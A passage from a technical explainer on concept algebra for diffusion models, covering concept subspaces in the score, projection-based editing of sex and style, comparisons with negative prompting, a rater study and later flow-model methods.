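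In the one-pixel picture, let brightness follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 4 at night and at 7 at noon. The pixel (3, 4) has a brightness of 5, so the derivative of the log density with respect to brightness is −(5 − 4) = −1 for night and −(5 − 7) = 2 for noon. Brightness rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the time-of-day term is (−0.6, −0.8) at night and (1.2, 1.6) at noon. The shift from night to noon is (1.8, 2.4) for any paint. The shared term s₀ is (−0.12, −0.16) in both cases. At the pixel (4, 3), which is just as bright, the shift is (2.4, 1.8), so the concept's line differs by 16 degrees between the two pixels.

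Brightness and hue happen to change at right angles to each other, but the theorem does not guarantee this orthogonality, which editing by projection may need. If Z affected only the red intensity and W only the sum of red and green, the picture would still be separable, but Z's line would be along (1, 0) and W's along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart.

Wang and colleagues conclude that concept subspaces come from the structure of probability, not from a particular network or training method. The proof for images concerns the true score, which a trained network may not match. For language models, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the linear structure to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

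### How many dimensions a concept needs

Suppose Z has L possible values, and a concept distribution gives them probabilities q₁ to q_L. Let p_l(y) be the Z factor of the density for value l, and s_l(y) the gradient of its logarithm. The factor for the whole distribution is Σ q_l·p_l(y), and the gradient of its logarithm is

Σ q_l·∇p_l(y) / Σ q_l·p_l(y) = Σ π_l(y)·s_l(y), with π_l(y) = q_l·p_l(y) / Σ q_j·p_j(y).

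By Bayes' rule, π_l(y) is the probability that a picture y from this mixture has the value l. Wang and colleagues use such weights without saying what they are. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues give the formula for two groups in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026), and show that it holds at every noise level because adding noise doesn't change the proportions of a mixture.

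The weights sum to 1 for every distribution. If you subtract a baseline with weights c_l(y), the remaining coefficients π_l − c_l sum to 0, so the difference is a combination of s₂ − s₁, s₃ − s₁ and so on up to s_L − s₁. There are L − 1 of these vectors, so R_Z(y) has at most L − 1 dimensions. Hair colour with the values black, brown, blond and red needs at most three. A concept may need fewer dimensions than this limit. In the one-pixel picture, ten times of day would still take up only one dimension, because they affect the picture only through brightness.

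The small dimension is not evidence of separability, because the same calculation works for any concept with L values as long as the distribution of W stays fixed. For instance, a line always passes through the scores of any two prompts. Under separability, the line found with one distribution of W also works for the others.

With hundreds of artistic styles, a bound of L − 1 is not much help. But a style may be a combination of simpler choices, such as palette, brushstroke and texture. Suppose Z consists of K such components, the k-th with L_k values, and the part of the picture that Z affects divides into pieces that are independent once the components are known:

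p(y_Z | z) = p(y_Z₁ | z₁) · … · p(y_Z_K | z_K).

Taking logarithms again gives a sum with one term per component. Component k needs at most L_k − 1 dimensions, so style needs at most the sum of L_k − 1 over all components. For example, five palettes, four brushstrokes and three textures make 60 styles, and the bound falls from 59 dimensions to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Uselis and colleagues obtain a similar count as a lower bound for image encoders. Under their premises, m concepts with n values each require at least 1 + m(n − 1) dimensions.

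The proof by Wang and colleagues covers only distributions in which the components are independent, but painters do not combine palettes and brushstrokes at random. The weights π_l extend the proof to distributions in which they are dependent. The score of any mixture of styles is a weighted average of the scores of single styles. Each single-style score is a sum of one term per component, so the average is also such a sum and stays within the same nine dimensions. The assumption about the picture is harder to defend, since thick brushstrokes also change the texture.

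Neither bound limits a continuous concept such as age. Whole years from 0 to 100 give 101 values and a bound of 100 dimensions, and finer divisions raise the bound without limit. The true dimension depends on how pictures change with age. If the pictures for age t followed a bell curve of fixed width around a centre μ(t), the difference between the scores for two ages would be proportional to the difference between their centres. One dimension would then be enough if μ(t) moved along a straight line. But people grow taller, go grey and get wrinkles at different times of life, so the path bends, and each bend can add a dimension.

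Sorting people into "child", "adult" and "elderly" lowers the bound to two, but only for mixtures of those three groups with a fixed distribution of ages within each, which excludes "a 43-year-old".

### Averages and mixtures

The weights π_l(y) also explain what the midpoint between two scores means. Suppose a picture is a single number y, and two groups of pictures follow bell curves with variance 1 and centres −2 and 2. Their scores are −(y + 2) and −(y − 2), which average to −y. This is the score of a single group halfway between them, with variance 1 and centre 0.

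A population with half its members from each group has a different score. The probability that a picture y belongs to the right-hand group is π = 1/(1 + e^(−4y)), so the score is

−(1 − π)·(y + 2) − π·(y − 2) = −y + 2·(2π − 1) = 2·tanh(2y) − y.

tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at y = 0. At y = 1, the averaged score is −1, which points back towards zero, while the mixture's score is 0.93, which points towards the right-hand group. The samples also differ, since 68% of those from N(0, 1) lie between −1 and 1, compared with 16% of those from the mixture.

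Both scores lie on the line through the two groups' scores. The average is always halfway between them. The mixture's score is 98% of the way to the right-hand group's score at y = 1 and 2% of the way at y = −1. A half-and-half population therefore has no fixed position in the concept's subspace. The midpoint represents something between the two groups, which fits the androgynous nurses that Wang and colleagues obtained by averaging.

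This conclusion also holds with noise. When a² + σ² = 1, the noisy groups follow N(−2a, 1) and N(2a, 1). The averaged score is −y at every step, the same as for N(0, 1), so the program produces values between the two groups. The mixture's score is 2a·tanh(2ay) − y. At the start of generation, when a is close to 0, the two scores are almost identical, and they diverge only as the noise decreases.

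The relative sizes of the groups also affect the score noticeably at some noise levels but not at others. Suppose the groups are centred at −10 and 10, and one mixture is split 50:50 while another has 90% of its members on the right. At y = 10, the two scores agree to dozens of decimal places. They differ only near zero, where there are hardly any pictures to learn from. With noise at a = 0.1, the centres move to −1 and 1, and the scores at y = 1 are −0.24 and −0.03. Dennehy and colleagues show that diffusion models can recover the proportions from such intermediate levels, although some noise schedules weaken the information and cause the model to exaggerate one group. So if men and women form well-separated groups of pictures, an edit meant to change the proportion of women among mathematicians has to act at the noise levels where the groups overlap.

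### The deer and the nurse

Wang and colleagues give sex and species as an example of concepts that are not separable. Antlers are strong evidence that a deer is male but no evidence about the sex of a human, so the ratio of "male" to "female" densities depends on the species.

To test this, they built a direction for sex from prompts about deer, subtracting the score of "a doe on the grass" from the score of "a buck on the grass". They then took the score of "a portrait of a nurse" and replaced its component along this direction with that of "a man", but the nurse's sex did not change.

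A toy version shows why. Let a picture consist of three numbers for antlers, facial hair and fur, and let each kind of animal follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every entry and the centre given here:

| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 0, 5) |
| Human | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The score at y is the centre minus y. The shift from doe to buck is (3, 0, 0), and from woman to man it is (0, 2, 0). Projecting onto the doe-to-buck direction picks out the antler entry, which is −y₁ in both the woman's score and the man's, so replacing the woman's entry with the man's changes nothing.

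The real result agrees with the theory, but it is a single example and has another possible explanation. In the later steps, the noisy picture clearly shows a nurse. The network has rarely removed noise from such a picture under a caption about deer, so its outputs for "buck" and "doe" may be poor estimates of the score. The edit could fail for that reason even if sex and species did not interact.

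### How often concepts interact

One can also measure an interaction directly. Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, a paper on robot control, compare the score for two conditions together with the score obtained by adding their separate contributions to the unconditional score. They prove that the gap is

s(y | z, w) − [s(y | z) + s(y | w) − s(y)] = ∇ log [ p(z, w | y) / (p(z | y)·p(w | y)) ].

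The gap is zero if z adds no information about w once you know y. Separability guarantees this when the two concepts are independent to begin with. Estimating the gap takes only a few runs of the network.

Mitra and colleagues trained a model to plan flight paths for a simulated racing drone, given a track and a gate size. They made the speed in the training flights depend on the combination of the two. As they strengthened this interaction, the measured gap rose from 0.45 to 0.64. When they summed the separate scores for the two conditions, the number of gates the drone passed on unfamiliar combinations fell from 26 to 11 out of 30. When they used the joint score for both conditions, it passed 101 of 104 gates throughout. The gap was already 0.45 with no added interaction, partly because the measurement includes the network's own errors, so the raw number is hard to interpret without a comparison.

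For images, the formula with ŷ suggests that few pairs of concepts are exactly separable. Gender and medium, for example, would be separable only if, at any given noisy image, the average picture of a woman minus the average picture of a man were the same for oil paintings as for photos. This is unlikely to hold exactly, since a beard in an oil painting has visible brushwork. The interaction between the concepts may still be small enough for an edit to work.

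Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, reach a condition much like causal separability. Some invertible transformation must give each concept its own set of features. They report that style and content combine consistently well in practice. When they added the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the pictures came out wrong, presumably because both prompts determine the subject of the photo.

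In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) looked for separate features inside SDXL. She took 24 prompts naming animals, art styles, foods or accessories, and measured how each changed the network's activations relative to an empty prompt. Changes from the same category had cosines of 0.41 to 0.47, and changes from different categories had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33, so the categories are partly distinct. Bradley's definition of complete separation requires orthogonal parts, which would make the cosines between categories zero. Causal separability does not require orthogonality, so the overlap does not prove an interaction.

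Even perfectly separable data do not guarantee a separable model. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits, in which the colour has no effect on the shape. They generated pictures either from the score for digit and colour together or by adding separate scores, and counted how often both attributes came out right:

| Combinations in the training data | Score for both together | Separate scores added |
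|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally often | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Datasets of captioned images resemble the lower rows more than the top row. If most of the mathematicians in the training data are men, a model can learn a dependence between sex and profession that is unrelated to how either appears in an image.

### Separability at every noise level

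A diffusion model works with a different distribution of pictures at each step, and Wang and colleagues note that their results apply only if the noisy pictures are separable at every step. Pictures that are separable when clean may not be once noise is added. In the one-pixel picture, the same amount of noise changes the hue of a dark pixel more than the hue of a bright one, so the noisy hue depends on the time of day as well as the paint.

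Interactions also do the most damage when pictures are noisy. Hardly any clean picture could pass for both a nurse and a deer, so the two species' evidence about sex almost never conflicts. Under heavy noise, the same blur might become either, so the conflict over antlers affects the score.

At the noisiest steps, yₜ carries almost no information about the clean picture, so ŷ(x) is close to the average of all pictures for the prompt. Composability then depends on whether these averages are additive. As the noise decreases, additivity must also hold for details that the averages blur out, such as the strokes that make up a beard. Two concepts can therefore be nearly separable while the layout forms but interact strongly once the details appear.

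## Finding and editing a concept's subspace in the score

Causal separability guarantees that the score has a subspace for a concept, without identifying the vectors that span it. Wang and colleagues' method, concept algebra, finds the subspace by comparing prompts that differ only in the target concept. It then replaces the part of the original prompt's score that lies in that subspace.

### The procedure

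The user supplies an original prompt, a new prompt that has the desired value of the concept, and a set of spanning prompts x₀, x₁, …, x_k, which differ from one another only in the target concept. At each denoising step, the program then does the following:

1. It runs the network on the current noisy image once for each prompt, including the empty prompt needed for guidance.
2. It subtracts the noise prediction for x₀ from those for x₁ to x_k.
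3. It computes the singular vectors of these differences and keeps the leading ones. The projection onto their span is P.
4. It replaces the projected part of the original prediction:

   e_edit = (e_orig − P·e_orig) + P·e_new.

5. It applies guidance, e(∅) + s·[e_edit − e(∅)], removes a little noise and starts again with the new noisy image.

The program can use noise predictions because they are proportional to the scores at any given diffusion step. Under causal separability, the subtraction in step 2 cancels everything except the difference between two prompts' terms for the target concept. Enough of these differences span the whole subspace, although you never learn the individual terms.

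The singular vectors of a set of vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The first points in the direction that accounts for the most squared length in the set, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. They solve the problem of overlapping differences described in the background section, and they also help with errors in the network's predictions. Suppose two differences are (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0.1, 0), and the 0.1 is an error. These differences span a plane, so an exact projection would replace the second entry of the score as completely as the first. The singular values, which measure the importance of each direction, are 4.24 and 0.07, so it makes sense to drop the second direction.

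The user still has to choose how many directions to keep. With too few, the edit misses part of the concept, and with too many, it also replaces errors and traces of other concepts. For sex there is only one difference, so there is no choice to make. For a concept with many values, the choice of the first prompt, x₀, also has a small effect because it changes the leading singular vectors, though not the exact span of the differences.

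The edit can also be written as

e_edit = e_orig + P·(e_new − e_orig).

Concept algebra takes the change in the score from the original prompt to the new one and keeps only the part that lies in the concept's subspace. In Stable Diffusion's usual setting, the compressed picture has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries. Even with 28 spanning prompts, the projection P keeps at most 27 dimensions of the change.

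Guidance can be applied before or after the replacement with the same result, provided the scale is the same for both prompts. The empty prompt's prediction then contributes equally to both guided predictions, so the replacement leaves that contribution unchanged.

The main drawback is the extra runs of the network. Ordinary guided sampling needs two runs per step. Editing sex needs five, one for each prompt: the original prompt, the new prompt, "a man", "a woman" and the empty prompt. Editing style with Wang and colleagues' 28 style prompts needs about 30. Over 50 steps, the style edit needs about 1,500 runs, compared with 100 for ordinary sampling, although a program can process several prompts at once on suitable hardware.

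### Choosing the spanning prompts

The spanning prompts must vary the target concept while keeping the distribution of every other concept fixed. Wang and colleagues think this is often not too hard in practice. For sex, they use "a man" and "a woman", assuming that both prompts give the same distribution of age, clothing, background and so on.

The direction the program finds may include changes other than the intended one. Suppose the true shift from man to woman is (2, 0), but the training pictures captioned "a woman" also show younger people, which adds (0, 1). The program then finds the direction (2, 1). If the new prompt differs from the original by exactly the true shift, projecting that shift onto (2, 1) gives (1.6, 0.8). The edit makes only 80% of the intended change and also makes the person younger. This error occurs at every step, so a different random seed will not correct it.

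Spanning a concept also takes enough prompts. If you span hair colour with "black hair" and "brown hair" and then ask for blond, the program keeps only the part of the change that lies along the line from black to brown. In principle, one prompt for each value is enough. There are too many styles for that, so Wang and colleagues rely on a moderate number of prompts to cover the simpler choices that make up a style.

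The spanning prompts for style keep the subject of the picture being edited and vary the style, as in "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style". In theory any fixed subject would work, since separability makes the style directions the same for all subjects. But prompts about deer failed to change a nurse's sex, which is a good reason to keep the prompts close to that picture. The user then has to rewrite all 28 prompts for every new subject.

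Some later methods use another model to write the text that describes a concept. *IP-Composer* (2025) has a language model write variations of a concept and takes the leading singular vectors of their text embeddings. *Concept Lancet* (2025) collects many descriptions and scenes for each concept, so the vector estimated from them depends less on any one context. Both work with embeddings instead of scores, but the same approach could supply spanning prompts for concept algebra.

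### Changing the mathematician's sex

To correct the skew towards men in "a portrait of a mathematician", Wang and colleagues set the spanning prompts to "a man" and "a woman" and the new prompt to "a person". Here is one step with made-up predictions of only two numbers each:

| Prompt | Predicted noise |
|---|---|
| "a man" | (0.3, 0.5) |
| "a woman" | (0.1, 0.1) |
| "a portrait of a mathematician" | (0.6, 0.5) |
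| "a person" | (0.3, 0.4) |
| empty | (0.4, 0.4) |

The direction for sex is (0.1, 0.1) − (0.3, 0.5) = (−0.2, −0.4). The change from the original prompt to the new one is (−0.3, −0.1). Its dot product with the direction is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1, and the direction's dot product with itself is 0.2, so the projection is half the direction, (−0.1, −0.2). Adding it to the original prediction gives (0.5, 0.3). With a guidance scale of 7.5, the final prediction is (0.4, 0.4) + 7.5·(0.1, −0.1) = (1.15, −0.35). The program uses this prediction to remove some noise, and at the next step all five predictions are different.

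The edited samples included both men and women because the new prompt was "a person". Its score is that of a mixed population, which points towards whichever sex the noisy image already resembles, so some starting noises lead to men and others to women. The prompt "a woman" would have pushed every picture towards a woman.

For the androgynous figures described earlier, the target was instead the average of the scores for a male nurse and a female nurse. This average stays halfway between the two scores at every step, regardless of what has begun to emerge from the noise. The user can therefore choose between a mix of men and women and androgynous figures by changing how the target is computed.

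### Changing the style to Fauvism

The style example redoes the same portrait in Fauvism, an early twentieth-century way of painting with strong, unnatural colours. The original prompt is "a portrait of a mathematician", and the new prompt is "in Fauvism style". The program subtracts the prediction for one style prompt from those for the others, keeps the leading singular vectors of the differences, and replaces the portrait's component in their span.

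Wang and colleagues use only the original prompt for the first 20% of the steps. These steps settle the rough layout, such as where the head is and how much of the body is visible, before the style edit begins. Starting the edit late also reduces computation, because in a 50-step process the first ten steps need only two model runs each, while the other 40 need the full number. However, the style can no longer affect the rough layout. That matters little for Fauvism, but it would matter for a style such as Cubism, which breaks up the subject's shape.

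Wang and colleagues also used the same method to edit six pairs of values: dog and cat, beach and forest, formal and casual clothes, boy and old man, smiling and gloomy, and sunny and rainy. In one example, the dog in "a black dog sitting on the beach" became a cat. Wang and colleagues take the pictures as evidence that these concepts are subspaces, but pictures alone don't show how often the edits succeed.

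### What goes wrong when subspaces are not orthogonal

In both mathematician examples, the new prompt differs from the original in more than the target concept. "A person" omits the profession, and "in Fauvism style" omits the subject. The projection is meant to filter out these other differences, but it can fail when the subspaces are not orthogonal, as in the earlier example of the painted man.

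To find the error in general, write the original score as a_Z + a_W and the new one as b_Z + b_W. The Z terms belong to the target concept and the W terms to everything else. The intended result is b_Z + a_W, with the target concept from the new prompt and the rest from the original. Let P_Z be the orthogonal projection onto the target subspace. The edit gives

a_Z + a_W + P_Z(b_Z − a_Z) + P_Z(b_W − a_W).

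Since b_Z − a_Z already lies in the target subspace, P_Z leaves it unchanged, and a_Z cancels. What remains is

b_Z + a_W + P_Z(b_W − a_W).

The last term is the error. For example, let the target subspace be the horizontal axis, with a_Z = (1, 0), a_W = (1, 1), b_Z = (−1, 0) and b_W = (0, 0). The original score is a_Z + a_W = (2, 1) and the new one is b_Z + b_W = (−1, 0). Replacing the original score's horizontal entry with the new one gives (−1, 1), but the intended result is b_Z + a_W = (0, 1). The error is (−1, 0), which is the projection of b_W − a_W = (−1, −1) onto the horizontal axis.

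The error always lies inside the target subspace, so the other concepts keep their original terms and only the target concept comes out wrong. In the example, the program should have moved the target concept from 1 to −1 but moved it to −2. If you change the sex of a mathematician and the subspaces overlap, the profession's term stays the same, but the sex is set too strongly, too weakly or to a value that no prompt expresses.

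An edit can go wrong even when the concepts' directions are nearly orthogonal. Suppose a change of subject has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction for sex, about the average Uselis and colleagues found between different concepts in image encoders. If the change of subject is ten times as long as the change from man to woman, the error along the direction for sex is as long as the intended edit. An edit to Fauvism is even more prone to this error, because the new prompt lacks the entire subject and the style subspace has many dimensions that can pick up parts of the subject. But a viewer would hardly notice if the painting came out somewhat wilder or tamer than Fauvism, whereas an error of the same size in the direction for sex could turn a woman back into a man.

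The error vanishes when the new prompt shares the other concepts with the original, because then b_W = a_W. This is easy to arrange for sex, where the new prompt can be "a portrait of a female mathematician". For an unusual combination of subject and style, the new prompt has to contain the same combination that the network draws badly. Concept algebra would use only the style component of the network's prediction for that prompt, which may be better than the rest but isn't guaranteed to be.

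Alternatively, an oblique projection removes the other concepts along their own directions instead of at right angles. In the example, the other concepts vary along (1, 1), so the oblique projection sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0). It picks out (1, 0) from the original score and (−1, 0) from the new one, and the edit gives the correct (0, 1). But constructing it requires spanning prompts for everything that differs between the two prompts apart from the target concept. For "in Fauvism style", that is everything in the portrait except its style.

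### Negative prompting and the king

Users who want to keep something out of a picture usually write a negative prompt. In the form given by *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), the program computes

e(x) − λ·[e(n) − e(∅)],

where n is the negative prompt and λ is the strength. It moves away from n, but n normally contains more than the unwanted concept. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference from concept algebra with pictures for "king".

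Suppose the three entries of a prediction stand for maleness, humanity and royalty, and the empty prompt gives (0, 0, 0). Then "a man" is (1, 1, 0), "a woman" is (−1, 1, 0) and "a king" is (1, 1, 1). With "a man" as the negative prompt and λ = 1, the king becomes (0, 0, 1), which is royal but no longer human. Doubling λ gives (−1, −1, 1), which is female but even less human. Concept algebra uses the direction from "a man" to "a woman", which has no humanity component because both prompts are equally human. With "a woman" as the new prompt, it changes only the king's first entry and gives (−1, 1, 1), a queen.

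In practice, *VSF* (2025) explains, most programs replace the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the negative one, so they compute

e(n) + s·[e(x) − e(n)].

For the king, e(x) − e(n) is (0, 0, 1). At a scale of 7.5, the result is (1, 1, 7.5), compared with (7.5, 7.5, 7.5) for ordinary guidance. The formula amplifies only what a king has and a man lacks, so the king is much less emphatically male than under ordinary guidance, but he does not become a woman.

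*Concept Removal Guidance* similarly argues, in terms of probabilities, that the absence of a concept described in free text is not a single coherent alternative. Something that is "not a man" could be a woman, a horse or an empty throne. Concept algebra avoids this ambiguity by requiring the user to specify a replacement. It also needs no strength setting. However, a user who only wants to remove an object may find it awkward to name a replacement.

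Some recent versions of negative prompting also use projection. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) argues that plain subtraction damages the positive prompt. Its method works on activations inside the network and subtracts only the part of the negative signal that is orthogonal to the positive prompt's directions. This projection protects the positive prompt as a whole, whereas the projection in concept algebra isolates a single concept.

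### The toy and the mask

A subspace can also correspond to a region of the image. The vectors whose entries are zero outside a chosen region form a subspace, and projecting onto it sets every entry outside the region to zero, which is the same as applying a mask. With a mask in place of P, the program uses the new prompt's score inside the region and the original prompt's score outside. Wang and colleagues include an example of this kind with a toy and the Eiffel Tower.

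The mask requires no spanning prompts and is automatically orthogonal to the rest of the picture, but it separates regions rather than concepts. Inside the masked region, the toy's shape, colour, lighting and style all come from the new prompt. A mask also can't isolate a concept that affects the whole picture, such as the weather. The two prompts may imply different light or perspective, so the edited region can fail to match its surroundings, and the network then has to smooth the border in later steps.

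If the user does not draw the region, a program can look for places where the predictions for two prompts differ most. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) does this with velocities in FLUX.1-dev. In one of its test pictures, a goat stands beside a cat, and the user wants to turn the goat into a horse. Both prompts mention the cat, but the usual settings apply stronger guidance to one prompt than to the other, so the velocities can also differ on the cat. Switching guidance off for the comparison greatly reduces this problem.

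### The rater study

The most systematic evidence that Wang and colleagues offer concerns combinations that rarely occur in training pictures, such as "a nuclear power plant in Baroque painting". They crossed seven subjects with seven styles to get 49 pairs and generated pictures with Stable Diffusion in three ways:

- **Direct prompting:** the prompt names both subject and style.
- **Score composition:** the program adds the style's score to the subject's score without projecting it.
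- **Concept algebra:** the program replaces the style component of the subject's score.

Ten raters saw the results in random order, next to one reference picture for the subject and one for the style, and ranked them by how well they matched both. Concept algebra ranked first in 47.6% of cases, score composition in 16.4% and direct prompting in 16.2%. In the remaining 19.8%, the raters found all the pictures bad. When at least one picture was acceptable, concept algebra ranked first 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

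This is a clear preference, and the comparison with score composition comes close to testing the projection itself. The raw style score also carries information about the subject, or about having no subject, which the projection is supposed to remove. But the pause in the first 20% of steps could produce part of the advantage. Those steps use a prompt without any style, so the nuclear power plant has time to form. A program could start with the same prompt and then switch to the full one without using a subspace.

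Others have found such switching useful. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes R2F, a method that starts with a common prompt, moves to the rare one as details appear, and also alternates between prompts to guide the image. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) asked people to rank several ways of combining concepts, including a concept with an artistic style, and neither switching nor alternating clearly beat the other. Wang and colleagues did not include switching among the three methods they compared. They also did not compare their style subspace with a random one of the same size, which would show how much the result depends on having found the right directions.

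The sample is also small because ten opinions about the same picture are not ten independent tests of the method. The seven subjects and seven styles were chosen to be difficult to combine, so the study cannot show how often concept algebra improves an ordinary prompt. A single ranking also does not show whether a picture lost because of its subject or its style, although the theory makes different predictions about the two.

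All of this work was done in 2023 on a version of Stable Diffusion that newer models have since surpassed, but rare combinations are still a problem. *RADIANCE* (2026) reports that a model may be able to draw dolphins and thorns, yet leave the thorns out of a picture of a thorny dolphin because it is so strongly biased toward ordinary dolphins.

### An outside test on professions

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) measured how well concept algebra balances men and women across 36 professions. The researchers were testing their own method, UCE, which permanently changes some of the weights through which the text affects the picture. For each profession, they generated 250 pictures, used CLIP to classify the sex of the people in them, and computed the deviation from an even split. The deviation is 0 when half the people are men and half are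 women, and 1 when all are the same sex.

| Profession | Stable Diffusion | Concept algebra | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average of all professions | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Concept algebra reduced the majority sex's share from about 94% to about 63% for CEOs, but only from 99.5% to 95.5% for nurses. The deviation fell in 29 professions and rose in seven, mostly by small amounts. Concept algebra did better than UCE in 13 professions, but a group of jobs in which it changed very little made its average worse.

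The comparison favours UCE, which is tuned with the same classifier and measure as the final test. Its program repeatedly generates pictures, uses CLIP to count the men and women, and adjusts the strength of the edit for each profession until the split is nearly even. Concept algebra has no such feedback, since it takes the sex component from another prompt. But the lack of feedback does not explain the result for nurses. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" gives 50% men in Stable Diffusion, so a perfect replacement with that prompt as the target should have brought the deviation for nurses close to zero.

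One possible reason is that the target "a person" favours whichever sex the noisy image already resembles. The edit leaves a nurse's uniform and hairstyle in place unless they are part of the difference between "a man" and "a woman". If the network associates these details with women, the half-finished picture begins to look like a woman, and from then on the target also points towards a woman. An interaction between sex and profession could have the same effect. One could tell the two explanations apart by using "a man" as the target for half the pictures and "a woman" for the other half. If the nurses then came out evenly split, the target was the cause.

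*MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) also includes concept algebra in a table of biases, but its figures for the method match those of Gandikota and colleagues to the second decimal place in all nine professions shown, so they aren't a second test. The paper also measures how much each method changes the pixels in pictures of occupations it isn't supposed to edit. The average changes for concept algebra ranged from 102 to 162 and were larger than those for MIST in every case. It is unclear what this means, because concept algebra doesn't change the network's weights and edits one prompt at a time, so an occupation that nobody edits should produce exactly the same picture as before.

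### Successors on flow models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the rater study on a newer model, but several recent methods apply the same algebra to the velocities of flow-matching models. The closest is *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which removes nudity, objects and artistic styles from pictures made by FLUX.1-dev. At every step, it subtracts the velocity for the concept to be erased from the velocity for a harmless alternative, called the "anchor", and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

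They then compute the component c of the user's velocity v along this direction, with the direction d scaled to length 1. If c is below a threshold τ, which means that the picture is heading towards the unwanted concept, they correct the velocity:

v_new = v + γ·(τ − c)·d.

With γ = 1, the component ends up exactly at the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 3 and τ = −15, so a component of −20 becomes −20 + 3·5 = −5. A component of −10 is already above the threshold, so it doesn't change. Concept algebra differs mainly in that it replaces the component every time, with a value from another prompt. The threshold makes sense for erasure, since most prompts contain nothing to erase.

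It also has a weakness that concept algebra does not. A velocity contains terms that are the same for every prompt, including the current noisy picture. Subtracting one prompt's velocity from another's cancels these terms, but Zhang and colleagues take the component of the user's whole velocity, which still contains them. As a result, c can vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. They observe that it fluctuates around zero even for irrelevant prompts, and they chose a negative threshold partly to avoid reacting to these fluctuations. They report better results than existing erasure methods on all three kinds of content.

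The method needs two extra runs of the network per step for each concept. To avoid these runs, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the differences in advance for a number of prompts and storing their average for each step. This conflicts with the theory, in which the direction depends on the noisy image. *Constrained Edit Fields for Training-Free Flow Editing* (2026) also notes that the velocity change caused by a new prompt depends on the state of the picture. An average over many pictures may keep changes they share, such as a shift in overall colour, but it blurs anything tied to a position. It is likely to work better for a style than for an object that could be anywhere.

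Zhang and colleagues also found that their corrections become negligible in the final steps, so a program can stop making them before the end. Concept algebra's style edit instead skips the early steps. The two schedules suit different aims, since the early steps determine whether an object appears at all, which a style edit is meant to leave to the original prompt.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDC*, use a subspace to make several changes to an existing picture at once, such as a new colour for a cake, a different shape and some added strawberries. A language model splits the request into a series of prompts, each of which includes one more change than the last. The program follows all of these edits in parallel, records how far each has moved the picture from the original, and makes the resulting vectors orthogonal by subtracting from each its projections onto the earlier ones.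 It then splits the velocity of the full edit into the part inside their span and the part outside, keeps the first and weakens the second:

v_new = P·v + λ·(v − P·v).

With λ = 0, this would be the same operation as concept algebra's, which keeps only the part of a change that lies in the subspace. Jiang and colleagues weaken the part outside the subspace without removing it, because they found that it harmed the structure of the original picture, and in the later steps they stop weakening it. But their subspace comes from complete edits, not from prompts that differ in a single concept, so an unwanted change that accompanies one of the edits becomes part of the subspace and survives.

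*h-Flow* (2026) identifies the direction that restores the original picture and removes the edit's component along it, so that the edit cannot interfere with the restoration. As with concept algebra, this is harmless only if the edit and restoring directions are already orthogonal. Otherwise, the method discards part of the desired change, and the edit is weaker than requested.

These methods show that projecting differences between predictions is still useful on flow models, but each changes the procedure too much for its results to apply to concept algebra. FLUX.1-dev also dates from 2024. Repeating the original experiments on a newer model would require its raw predictions for several prompts at the same noisy image, which companies that offer their models only through an interface do not provide.

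## Text and image embeddings as the representation

Concept algebra needs between five and about 30 runs of the denoising network at every step. Editing the prompt's embedding, which is the output of the text encoder, takes much less computation because a program changes the embedding once, before generation starts, and then runs the ordinary sampler. For example, to turn the mathematician into a woman, the program could subtract the embedding of "a man" from that of "a woman" and add the difference to the prompt's embedding.

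An embedding edit adds the same vector at every step and for every starting noise, whereas a concept's direction in the score changes with the noisy picture. But the network that turns the embedding into a picture is not linear. A small shift δ in the embedding changes the predicted noise by roughly J·δ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the prediction with respect to the embedding. J depends on the noisy picture, the step and the rest of the prompt, so the same shift can have different effects on a photo and a painting, even if the embeddings are perfectly additive.

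CLIP produces two kinds of text embedding. It first computes a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and a final layer then produces one vector for the whole text, which CLIP compares with an image's vector. Stable Diffusion uses the token vectors, but most of the theory is about the single vector.

### Decomposable embeddings and ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, study sets of captions that combine values of several concepts, such as every pairing of some colours with some objects. They call the embeddings of such a set decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per concept value:

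u(colour, object) = u_colour + u_object.

The embeddings are decomposable exactly when the difference between any two of them does not depend on what their captions share. For example, "a green bike" minus "a red bike" must equal "a green house" minus "a red house". Arithmetic composability imposes the same condition on prompts that name their values. It also constrains prompts that leave a value open, such as "a person", whereas decomposability does not.

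The vectors in the sum are not unique, because one can add any vector to all the colours and subtract it from all the objects. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by centring:

u(colour, object) = u₀ + u_colour + u_object,

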